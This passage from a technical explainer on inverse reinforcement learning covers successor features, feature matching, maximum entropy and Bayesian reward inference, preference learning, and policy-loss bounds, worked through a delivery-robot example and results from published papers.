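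The method requires that b has some chance of choosing any action that π might choose, and that b's probabilities are known. For human experts, these probabilities usually have to be estimated. The method also becomes impractical for long runs. If b chooses evenly between two actions and π always picks one of them, only about one run in a million matches π's choices over 20 decisions, and that run has a weight of about a million.

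### Learning counts from single transitions

Temporal-difference learning avoids these products by using one transition at a time. After observing a move from s to s′, one adjusts the current estimate of the successor features towards the value that their Bellman equation requires:

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α[φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)]

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The next action a′ comes from the policy under evaluation rather than from the recording, so the data can come from a different policy. If one recorded run covers the first half of a route and another covers the second, the method can combine them to estimate the counts for the whole route.

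Klein, Geist and Pietquin (2011), in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning*, introduced a least-squares version called LSTD-μ. It requires neither complete expert trajectories nor a simulator for the policies that an IRL algorithm considers along the way. It assumes that the successor features are themselves linear in some basis functions β, so that ψ(s, a) = Zᵀβ(s, a) for an unknown matrix Z. For a policy that always takes action π(s) in state s, Z is the solution of AZ = B, where

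A = Σ β(s, a)[β(s, a) − γβ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ and B = Σ β(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ

Both sums run over the recorded transitions. If the basis functions cannot represent the true successor features, the estimates remain biased no matter how much data there is.

Poor coverage is a more serious problem. Suppose all the recorded deliveries took the short route, and each state-action pair has its own basis function. The row of A for taking the long route in S contains only zeros, so the equations have no unique solution. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to A, which makes the solution unique but sets the long route's estimated counts to zero. With a grass weight of −1, the long route's estimated return is then 0 instead of 0.916, and the short route wrongly appears better. Checking the fit to the recorded transitions would not reveal this error, because the estimates still fit them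 almost perfectly.

When the data cover the relevant states, estimating the counts may not be the hardest part of IRL. The same researchers ran an experiment with an inverted pendulum, using data from a random policy that explored the pendulum's states well. Replacing the LSTD-μ estimates with almost exact counts from a simulator made little difference to how much data the IRL algorithm needed, because finding a good policy required more data than estimating its counts.

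### Neural networks for successor features

A neural network can estimate successor features without hand-made basis functions. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) uses only recorded expert behaviour to train a network to predict φ(s, a) plus its own discounted prediction for the next step. If the policy under evaluation reaches states the expert never visited, the network has no relevant data there, and its errors spread to earlier states. The paper therefore starts with a policy that already imitates the expert closely.

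The method was tested on records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each state had 46 measurements, and the action was one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The learned policy chose the same dose level as the clinicians 79% of the time, compared with 39% when LSTD-μ estimated the counts and 20% for random choices. All the IRL methods started from the same policy and features.

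However, that starting policy already agreed with the clinicians 80% of the time, and the method did not converge without it. The result shows that the network's estimates, unlike the LSTD-μ estimates, were good enough to preserve a good policy, but not that they would be accurate for a policy that treats patients differently from the clinicians. IRL added a reward function that could explain the treatment choices, and clinical experts found its main patterns sensible.

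Monte Carlo runs provide a standard error, but ordinary temporal-difference learning gives only an estimate. *AKF-SR* (Malekzadeh, Salimibeni and colleagues, 2022) also measures uncertainty by learning the successor representation with a Kalman filter, which treats each transition as a noisy measurement of the unknown values and tracks their covariance. In the delivery example, a filter with a separate estimate for each state-action pair would remain very uncertain about the long route if all the data came from the short one. However, the uncertainty depends on the assumed level of measurement noise, and a poor choice can make the filter diverge.

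### Successor feature matching

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use learned successor features to train a policy whose counts approach the expert's. They avoid Monte Carlo estimates of the policy's counts because these vary too much when γ is close to 1. Instead, they reuse transitions that earlier versions of the policy collected:

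μ(π) = E[ψ̄(s) − γψ̄(s′)]/(1 − γ)

Here ψ̄(s) is the average of π's successor features over its actions in s, and the expectation is over recorded transitions from s to s′. Along any run, the discounted differences add up to

[ψ̄(s₀) − γψ̄(s₁)] + γ[ψ̄(s₁) − γψ̄(s₂)] + … = ψ̄(s₀)

because everything after the first term cancels. A recorded run along the long delivery route can therefore give the short route's counts, provided that ψ̄ is already correct for the short route.

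That condition is a limitation because the terms cancel for any function in place of ψ̄, so the formula cannot correct inaccurate successor features. The proof also assumes that later transitions appear in the data in proportion to their discount. Sampling all recorded steps equally would break this assumption.

The main experiment covered ten tasks with a simulated cheetah, quadruped and walker. The learner received the states, but not the actions, of one expert demonstration and then practised for a million steps. Its average return over ten repetitions, measured relative to a random policy and the expert, was 16% higher than the best competing method's. It had the highest average on six of the ten tasks. The competing methods included behaviour cloning, which also used the expert's actions.

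The advantage was largest when Jain and colleagues replaced the reinforcement-learning algorithm with a weaker one. With the stronger algorithm, their method scored 672 on the quadruped's running task, while two adversarial methods, which train a second network to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, scored 434 and 289. With the weaker algorithm, the scores were 706, 107 and 94.

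These returns are only indirect evidence that the estimated counts were accurate. The returns also depended heavily on the features. The best features overall came from a network that learned to predict the next state. With features from a fixed random network, the walker's score on the walking task fell from 917 to 244, while the quadruped's score on the standing task fell only from 942 to 914.

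## Inferring the weights, and matching an expert without them

A policy with the same expected feature counts as an expert has the same expected return, whatever the weights are. If the counts are close, the returns are close too, provided the weights are not too large. A learner can therefore imitate an expert well without knowing the reward. The weights are needed to judge policies that behave differently from the expert, or to plan in a new environment.

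### Close counts guarantee close returns

Let x = μ(π) − μ_E be the difference between a policy's feature counts and the expert's. The difference in return is w · x, and two standard inequalities limit its size:

|w · x| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖x‖₂

|w · x| ≤ |w₁||x₁| + … + |wₖ||xₖ| ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖x‖∞

The 2-norm ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of x, the 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in w, and the infinity norm ‖x‖∞ is the largest absolute value in x. Abbeel and Ng use the first inequality and assume ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. This implies ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, so the returns differ by at most the Euclidean distance between the counts. Under the same assumption, the second inequality limits the difference in returns to ‖x‖∞, which is never larger than ‖x‖₂.

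In the delivery example, suppose the expert takes the long route and another robot takes the short one. Their counts differ by 0.9 for grass, 1.71 for pavement and 0.081 for delivery. The first bound is 1.93 and the second is 1.71. For the owner with weights (−1, −0.2, 2), scaled so that their 1-norm is 1, the true gap is only 0.12. The second bound is much larger because it must also hold for an owner who cares only about pavement. That owner has weights (0, 1, 0) and a gap of exactly 1.71, so no smaller bound holds for every owner.

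A policy that matches the expert's feature counts is guaranteed only the return the expert actually earns, including the effect of any mistakes. If the owner means to take the long route but takes the short one a fifth of the time, a policy that matches the owner's counts repeats the error and earns 0.08 less return on average than always taking the long route.

### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng search for a policy that matches the expert by alternating between guessing weights and finding the best policy for them. The simpler of their two algorithms keeps track of a point μ̄, the feature counts of a mixture of the policies found so far, and moves it towards μ_E:

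1. Choose any policy, compute its feature counts and set μ̄ equal to them.
2. Set w = μ_E − μ̄. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Find the best policy for the reward w · φ and compute its feature counts μ.
4. Move μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ: μ̄ ← μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄) · (μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖₂²] (μ − μ̄).
5. Go back to step 2.

The weights in step 2 point from the mixture's feature counts towards the expert's, so the expert has a higher expected reward than the mixture under these weights. The best policy for these weights has at least as high an expected reward as the expert, so its counts lie at least as far in that direction as the expert's. Moving μ̄ towards those counts therefore brings it closer to μ_E.

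Take the long delivery route as the expert and the short route as the first guess. Step 2 gives

w = (0, 2.71, 0.729) − (0.9, 1, 0.81) = (−0.9, 1.71, −0.081)

These weights reward pavement and penalise delivery, which is the opposite of what the owner wants. The delivery weight is negative only because the short route delivers one step sooner, which gives it a higher discounted count. But under these weights the long route returns 4.58 and the short route 0.83, so step 3 finds the long route. Its counts equal the expert's, so the algorithm stops with the right policy even though the reward it inferred is wrong.

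Now suppose the robot can also wait in S, which is paved. Under the same weights, waiting forever returns 17.1, so step 3 produces a policy of never leaving, with counts (0, 10, 0). Step 4 moves μ̄ about a fifth of the way towards these counts, to (0.72, 2.78, 0.65), and the next weights are (−0.72, −0.07, 0.08). All three weights now have the right sign, and the best policy for them is the long route. The algorithm corrected the first weights only because, once the robot could wait, they led to behaviour unlike the expert's.

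When the algorithm stops, a designer can run the mixture whose counts are μ̄. The designer can also inspect the individual policies and pick one, since for any w of the permitted size at least one of them comes within ε of the expert's return.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of iterations is at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

The proof shows that each iteration multiplies the distance to μ_E by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)). For k = 3, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this gives an upper bound of about 309,000 iterations, each with its own planning problem. The delivery example needed one or two. Like the bound on the number of demonstrations, this bound shows that the method works in the worst case but gives little information about a typical run.

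The other algorithm replaces step 2 with a search for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the largest margin. A support vector machine solves the same problem to separate two groups of points, and solving it requires a quadratic-programming solver. The projection algorithm doesn't need one, and it converged slightly faster on the 128 by 128 grids.

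### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng also tested whether feature matching can copy a style of driving. In their simulator, a car travels along a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. They ran the algorithm for 30 iterations with the 15 features for position and distance, then picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

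| Style | Collisions, demonstrated | Collisions, learned | Collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0 | 0 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

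The last two drivers collided equally often, but the inferred weights differ. The nasty driver's reward includes a substantial bonus for collisions. For the driver who ignores other cars, collisions have almost no weight, while the middle lane has a weight of 0.81. These weights fit the researchers' descriptions of the two styles, although their theory does not guarantee this match.

The match was looser for some features. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32% for the learned policy. If the reward depended only on being in that lane, their values would differ by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm qualitatively reproduced every style. They could not measure returns because nobody had specified a true reward for any of the styles.

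### What optimal behaviour rules out

If matching the expert is not enough, one has to find out which weights are compatible with the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this set for an expert who always acts optimally. If the expert takes action a in state s, then for every alternative b

w · [ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b)] ≥ 0

where ψ are the successor features of the expert's policy. Each inequality keeps the half of weight space on one side of a plane through the origin. The compatible weights are those that satisfy all the inequalities.

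The delivery robot has a choice only in S, so a demonstration of the long route gives one inequality:

−0.9 w_grass + 1.71 w_pavement − 0.081 w_delivery ≥ 0

Both owners' weights satisfy it, as do the reversed preferences from the projection algorithm, zero weights, and any positive multiple of a solution. Requiring ‖w‖₁ = 1 or ‖w‖₂ = 1 excludes the zero vector and fixes the scale. One can also fix a single weight, for example by setting the delivery weight to 2, but this assumes that its sign is known. None of these conventions determines the direction of w, which requires more inequalities or further assumptions.

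Some demonstrations are much more informative than others. Brown and Niekum give the example of a small grid with white cells and a grey one. A demonstration that starts far from the grey cell may not show whether grey is worse than white, but one that starts in a corner where the expert has to avoid the grey cell gives the same information as the expert's complete policy.

They also prove that any non-constant reward compatible with the complete policy leads to a new policy with no loss under the true reward. This result needs an exception for ties. With weights (1.9, 1, 0), the long and short delivery routes both return 2.71, so both are optimal. A robot that learned these weights might take the short route, which reduces the return by 0.396 for the owner whose grass weight is −1.

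### Which comparisons survive the ambiguity

One can often compare two policies without knowing the weights. By Farkas' lemma, policy A is at least as good as policy B for every compatible w if and only if μ_A − μ_B is a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors in the inequalities.

A single inequality is enough to rank only a few pairs of policies. A robot that takes the long route 80% of the time is at least as good as one that takes it 50% of the time, because their counts differ by 0.3 times (−0.9, 1.71, −0.081). But we can't tell from the demonstration whether sending the robot is better than leaving it at home, where all its counts, and therefore its return, are zero. The long route's return is 0.916 with weights (−1, −0.2, 2) and −1.28 with weights (−1, −0.5, 0.1), and both sets of weights fit the demonstration.

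Observing the owner on another map narrows the possible weights. Suppose the detour there crosses four paved cells after S instead of two, so its counts are (0, 4.10, 0.59), and the owner takes the short route. If pavement has a weight of −0.2 and delivery a weight of 2, the grass weight must be between −1.18 and −0.56. The two choices rule out the weights (−0.9, 1.71, −0.081), under which a longer walk on pavement is better. They also imply that the original long route is at least as good as the longer detour, although the owner never chose between them.

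However, we cannot tell from any number of such maps whether the robot should stay at home. Adding c to the weights of grass and pavement and 10c to the weight of delivery raises the return of every route that ends in a delivery by exactly 10c, as if the robot earned an extra c on every step, including those in the end state. The routes keep their ranking, but their returns relative to staying at home change.

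This is a special case of a general result in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Behaviour in one environment determines the reward at best up to the discounted changes in some function of the state. The features restrict which of these changes are possible, because the new reward must also be a weighted sum of the features.

### Maximum entropy

Real experts do not always act optimally. If the owner takes the long route on eight days out of ten, the only weights that make both choices optimal are those for which the routes tie. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that better runs are more likely. If F is the sum of the features along a run and every move succeeds, the probability of the run is

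P(run) = exp(w · F)/Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · F) over all possible runs. Runs with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a run about 2.7 times as likely.

This formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over runs match the expert's expected feature counts, and the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which makes some runs more likely than others only as much as matching the counts requires. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers for the matching constraints, one for each feature.

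To fit the weights, one maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The average log-probability is w · μ̂_E − log Z(w), where μ̂_E is the average of F over the demonstrations. The derivative of log Z(w) is the model's own expected feature counts, μ(w), so the gradient is

μ̂_E − μ(w)

A feature's weight rises if the expert collects more of it than the model predicts and falls if the expert collects less. At the maximum, the model's expected feature counts match the expert's, so the guarantee about returns applies.

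In the delivery example, zero weights give each route a probability of 1/2. If the owner takes the long route in eight demonstrations out of ten, the gradient at zero weights is (−0.27, 0.513, −0.024), using discounted features. Every later gradient is also a multiple of the difference between the two routes' counts. Starting from zero, the weights therefore end at (−0.33, 0.63, −0.03), which give the long route a probability of 80% but again reward pavement and penalise delivery. The weights (−3.5, −0.7, 7) fit equally well. Maximum entropy selects a single distribution over runs, but several weight vectors can produce it.

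The scale of the weights does affect the predictions in this model. With the original weights (−1, −0.2, 2), the long route has a probability of 60%, and multiplying the weights by 10 raises this to 98%. If all the demonstrations take the long route, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow, so there is no best-fitting w unless large weights are limited or penalised. Ziebart and colleagues describe a penalty on the absolute value of each weight, with a heavier penalty when the feature's count in the demonstrations is less certain.

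"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its model on 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the type of road, speed, number of lanes and turns. Listing every route was impossible, so the paper calculated the expected feature counts by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start. It trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips, then compared each model's most likely route with the driver's actual route on 7,403 other trips.

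| Model | Average distance shared with the actual route | Routes at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Separate choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy's lead over the other models was statistically significant but modest. Its routes shared 6.4 percentage points more distance with the actual routes than the fastest routes did, compared with 4.9 for the model with separate choices at each junction and 2.9 for maximum margin.

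### When luck affects the outcome

Random transitions complicate the model, because the expert chooses the actions but not their outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues multiply the formula for each run by the probabilities of its transitions and assume that randomness has little effect on behaviour. This biases the modelled expert towards risk. For example, with a grass weight of −1, the gate route returns either 1.42 or −0.38, and the short route always returns their average, 0.52. The average of exp(1.42) and exp(−0.38) is 2.41, and exp(0.52) is 1.68, so the modelled expert takes the gate route 59% of the time.

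Gleave and Toyer recommend maximum causal entropy for such environments. It assumes that the expert maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, given only what the expert knows at the time. In the infinite-horizon form, the expert's action probabilities are

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q averages over random outcomes before the exponential is applied, so the gate route and the short route each have probability 1/2. If nothing is random, the two versions are equivalent.

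*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies how to fit this model when the number of steps is finite. One method maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions. Another minimises J(w) − w · μ̂_E, where J(w) is the highest attainable expected return plus entropy bonus for the weights w. The two methods agree if transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the likelihood can have several local optima, but the second method's objective is always convex because J(w) is a maximum of functions that are linear in w.

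Changing the weights in a direction where J has no curvature leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations cannot determine the weights in that direction. In the delivery example, two of the three directions have no curvature. One is (1.9, 1, 0), which adds the same amount to both routes. In the remaining directions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of the weights, scaled by the curvature, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when transitions are deterministic and the expert follows the model. They leave tests on practical problems to future work.

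### Adding recordings of unknown quality

Expert demonstrations are often scarce, while recordings of other people are plentiful. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2015 conference paper reposted in 2026, use such recordings without labelling them as good or bad. They assume that similar trajectories should have similar returns, and subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood in proportion to

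Σ s(i, j) [w · (Fᵢ − Fⱼ)]²

The sum runs over all pairs of recordings, and s(i, j) measures how similar recordings i and j are. The penalty is quadratic in w, so it has the same effect as a normal prior centred on zero. The extra recordings indicate which combinations of weights should stay small, namely those that would assign very different returns to similar trajectories, but they do not show which behaviour is better.

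The researchers tested this on a simulated four-lane highway with one expert demonstration and 20 other recordings, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The method led to fewer collisions and went off the road less often than ordinary maximum entropy when at least about 15% of the extra recordings came from drivers with the expert's reward. When none did, it performed worse, and adding more recordings made it worse still. The method therefore needs some good driving in the extra data, which is hard to check when nobody has labelled it.

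Another assumption is that a single w explains all the demonstrations, which fails when the experts have different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* sorts demonstrations into groups while fitting separate maximum-entropy weights to each group. In a 6 by 6 grid, the method separated 20 unlabelled trajectories by expert, one of whom preferred grass and the other rocks. It also inferred which cells were forbidden, but wrongly included some that neither expert had any reason to visit.

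### Bayesian inference

The methods so far return a single weight vector, even if very different ones fit almost as well. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a probability for every w. It starts from a prior P(w) and multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations D:

P(w | D) ∝ P(w) Π exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q*(s, b))

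The product runs over the demonstrated state-action pairs. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards under the weights w. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes c as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose optimal actions. When c = 0, the expert chooses at random, and when c is large, the expert almost always chooses the best action.

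Suppose the owner's grass weight is either −1 or −0.5, with equal prior probability, and the other weights are −0.2 and 2. The long route is better by 0.396 in the first case and worse by 0.054 in the second. With c = 5, the owner takes it with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.43 in the second. After three demonstrations of the long route, the probability that the grass weight is −1 rises from 50% to 89%. With c = 1, it rises only to 65%. Since the likelihood depends on the product of c and w, the demonstrations cannot determine both c and the scale of the weights, so one of them has to be fixed.

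The prior matters most where the data contain no information. With the independent standard normal priors of *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, demonstrations of the long route would make the average weights a multiple of (−0.9, 1.71, −0.081), which again favors pavement and penalizes delivery. The posterior would at least remain wide in the two flat directions. A prior that requires a positive delivery weight and a negative pavement weight would exclude these preferences by adding knowledge about the owner that the demonstrations lack.

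The formula assumes that the expert's choices are independent once the values Q* are fixed, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states. An owner who takes the same route every day out of habit breaks this assumption, but the formula still counts a hundred recordings of that route as a hundred separate decisions. A teacher who deliberately picks informative examples also breaks it. Brown and Niekum developed a Bayesian method for that case, which learns more from such examples than the standard method does.

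Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy also model mistakes differently. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first step. Under maximum entropy, each path has a probability of 1/3. In the Bayesian model, the expert first chooses between two equally good actions, so the separate path has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Maximum entropy suits an expert who compares complete routes, and it did better on the taxi data. The Bayesian model suits an expert who decides at each junction and expects to act optimally from then on.

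There is usually no formula for the posterior, so most methods draw samples from it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the original procedure, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The method repeatedly proposes a change to the weights, solves the planning problem for the new weights, and uses the resulting likelihood to decide whether to accept the change. The demonstrations can be incomplete, or even unconnected state-action pairs. Solving a planning problem for every proposal takes a lot of computation, but the samples represent many plausible rewards, which one can use to judge a policy. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments, whereas methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

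### Pairwise preferences

Comparisons between two recorded runs avoid the planning problem. The Bradley-Terry model from the section on learned features gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · (F_A − F_B))

This probability has the same exponential form as in the maximum entropy model, but with only two possible runs. Computing it requires only the features of those two runs, without a search over other routes or any transition probabilities. With a normal prior over w, the posterior still has no simple formula, but sampling from it is fast.

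The model assumes that people compare runs by their total return and make more mistakes when the returns are close. It does not assume that they can perform the task; for example, someone who cannot fly a helicopter may still recognise the better of two flights.

The questioner can also choose runs that the expert would never produce, such as by asking the delivery robot's owner to compare the long route with leaving the parcel at home. No demonstration on any map can reveal this preference. If the model is right, all three weights can be calculated from the exact answer probabilities for this question and two others, which compare the long route with the short one and with the longer detour. Estimating these probabilities takes many answers, though. An owner who always gives the same answer to a question reveals only which side of a plane the weights are on. Gleave and Toyer point out that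 preference questions can avoid the ambiguity of demonstrations but require more mental effort from the person.

### Learning rewards from responses in games

Changing the situation to learn more about someone's reward is especially useful when that person responds to one's own behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. For example, rangers choose how to patrol a reserve, and poachers then choose where to go. The follower's reward is linear in known features, and the follower picks better actions with exponentially higher probability.

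If ψ(b) is the average feature list for the follower's action b under the leader's strategy, the log-odds of two actions are

log [P(b)/P(b′)] = η w · [ψ(b) − ψ(b′)]

where η measures how reliably the follower chooses. Each action beyond the first adds one linear equation in the weights. Recovering k weights from a single leader strategy therefore requires at least k + 1 follower actions and k linearly independent equations. The delivery robot's junction has two actions, so it gives one equation for three weights.

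Even so, some errors in the weights are harmless. Bergerault and colleagues ask whether the inferred reward leads the leader to a good strategy. They prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed leader strategy is enough to ensure this, because two different rewards can produce identical responses to the current patrol but require different patrols in future.

The algorithm therefore varies the leader's strategy. After each response, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood and chooses the next strategy to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. After K responses, the leader's expected loss is roughly proportional to √(k/K), which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires an initial exploration phase whose length grows exponentially with η, but the algorithm can run without it.

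In simulated anti-poaching games, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including some that learned from players already at an equilibrium. The simulated poachers followed the assumed response model exactly, so the test does not show how well the algorithm would work against poachers who choose differently.

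## Evaluating a policy under many plausible weights

Bayesian methods usually represent the posterior as a list of N sampled weight vectors. To evaluate a policy under all of them, compute its feature counts μ once and stack the samples as the rows of a matrix W, which then has N rows and k columns. The product

Wμ

is a list of N expected returns, one for each sample.

Suppose the posterior over the reward weights of the delivery robot's owner has three equally likely samples. The grass weight is −0.1 in the first, −0.2 in the second and −1.2 in the third. In all three, the pavement weight is −0.2 and the delivery weight is 2.

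| Grass weight | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.33 | 0.916 | 0.414 |
| −0.2 | 1.24 | 0.916 | 0.324 |
| −1.2 | 0.34 | 0.916 | −0.576 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.916 | 0.054 |

The short route is better on average and under two of the three samples, but much worse under the third.

Because the return is linear in w, a policy's average return equals its return under the average weights, so computing it doesn't require separate samples. Here the average grass weight is −0.5, which gives the short route an average return of 0.97. Samples are still necessary for estimating how much the returns vary and how likely one policy is to beat another.

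Subtracting two policies' returns sample by sample, which gives W(μ_A − μ_B), shows which policy is better under each sample. Their ranges of returns can overlap even when one policy is always better. For example, suppose the grass weight is −1, the pavement weight is −0.2 and the delivery weight could be anything from 1 to 3. The short route then returns between −0.29 and 1.33, and the long route between 0.187 and 1.645. These ranges overlap, but the long route is better by at least 0.315 for every possible delivery weight.

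### What the matrix product saves

Solving for a policy's value function directly takes on the order of |S|³ operations, where |S| is the number of states, so evaluating the policy under N rewards takes O(N|S|³). *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) points out that using feature counts reduces this to O(|S|³ + Nk), where k is the number of features. For 1,000 states, 64 features and 100,000 sampled rewards, this means about a billion operations instead of 100 trillion.

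Most of this saving is possible without a linear reward, since one can solve for the occupancies u once and take the dot product of u with each sampled reward function. The linear form becomes essential when there are too many states to list, such as all the possible screens in a video game. One can still estimate 64 feature counts by averaging over recorded runs, whereas each sampled nonlinear reward network would have to process all the recorded frames again.

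All N returns use the same estimate of μ, so drawing more weights does not reduce the error in that estimate. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves an error bound for successor features learned from a single trajectory. The trajectory may come from a different policy if that policy covers the one under evaluation. The bound holds simultaneously for all weights up to a given 1-norm, so one can choose the weights after collecting the data. In the paper's example, a company can use the same records to evaluate one restocking policy under many inventory costs.

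### Value at risk

The α-value at risk (α-VaR) of an uncertain quantity Z is its α-quantile, the smallest number z for which P(Z ≤ z) is at least α. Papers apply VaR to both returns and losses. For returns, the bad outcomes are in the lower tail, so α is small (e.g. 0.05) and a higher VaR is better. For losses, they are in the upper tail, so α is close to 1 (e.g. 0.95) and a lower VaR is better.

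In the delivery example, the 0.05-VaR of the return is 0.34 for the short route and 0.916 for the long one. Each value is that route's lowest return, because there are three equally likely samples. VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, unlike conditional value at risk, which averages them.

This VaR measures only uncertainty about the weights. It does not account for random events during a run, so the gate route has the same VaR as the short route even though the gate route's individual runs vary.

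### Policy loss needs the best policy too

Policy loss is the difference between the best possible return and the return of the policy under evaluation:

loss(π, w) = max over π′ of w · μ(π′) − w · μ(π)

The matrix product gives only the second term. The first depends on the best policy, which can change with w, so each sample requires solving a new planning problem. In the delivery example, this only requires comparing two routes. The short route's losses under the three samples are 0, 0 and 0.576, and the long route's are 0.414, 0.324 and 0.

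Choosing a policy by its lowest return can give a different answer from choosing by its largest loss. Suppose the grass weight is either −0.1 or −0.7. The short route's lowest return is 0.79 and the long route's is 0.916, so the long route looks safer. But the short route's largest loss is only 0.126, compared with 0.414 for the long route. The lowest return is the better criterion for an owner who needs a guaranteed minimum, and the largest loss is better for one who wants to avoid missing a much better option.

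If planning is too slow, one can compare the policy with a few others whose feature counts are known. This gives a lower bound on the policy's loss, because the best policy may be better than any of them.

The amount of computation needed to calculate policy loss also depends on where the samples come from. Standard Bayesian IRL already solves a planning problem for each proposed w to compute its likelihood, so finding the best return takes almost no extra computation. Methods that learn from preferences avoid planning when they sample the weights, so calculating policy loss would reintroduce planning, the slowest step.

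We can also compare losses only after fixing the scale of the weights, and the choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose the third sample's grass weight is −1.5 instead of −1.2. With the delivery weight fixed at 2, the long route has the higher mean return, 0.916 against 0.88. If we instead scale each weight vector to a 1-norm of 1, the short route has the higher mean, 0.37 against 0.34. This scaling shrinks the third sample the most, so its large grass penalty has less influence on the mean.

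### A worst-case bound and a posterior bound

Brown and Niekum developed two upper bounds on policy loss in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The simpler one applies the infinity-norm bound from the previous section. If the expert is optimal and the weights have a 1-norm of 1, the loss is at most ‖μ_E − μ‖∞, the largest absolute difference between the expert's feature counts and the policy's.

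This bound requires complete demonstrations but no planning or posterior. It may depend on a reward function that is very unlikely given the expert's actions.

The posterior bound takes those actions into account:

1. Draw N weight vectors with Bayesian IRL, keeping the 1-norm at 1.
2. Calculate the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at position Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up.

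Here α sets which quantile of the loss to bound, and z allows for the limited number of samples. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The sampler in the experiments ran for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth one after that, which left 495 samples. For α = 0.95, the procedure reports the 478th smallest loss instead of the 471st, the ordinary 95% quantile.

The correction assumes that the samples are independent, but successive samples from a Markov chain are not. It also can't correct a wrong model of the expert. When Brown and Niekum generated demonstrations with 20% random actions but set c = 50, which assumes a nearly optimal expert, the reported bound was often lower than the true loss. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound.

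The main experiment used 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain. Each move had a 30% chance of going sideways. The researchers trained a policy with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and compared the posterior bound with Syed and Schapire's older guarantee, based on Hoeffding's inequality.

| Upper bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
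| Posterior, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

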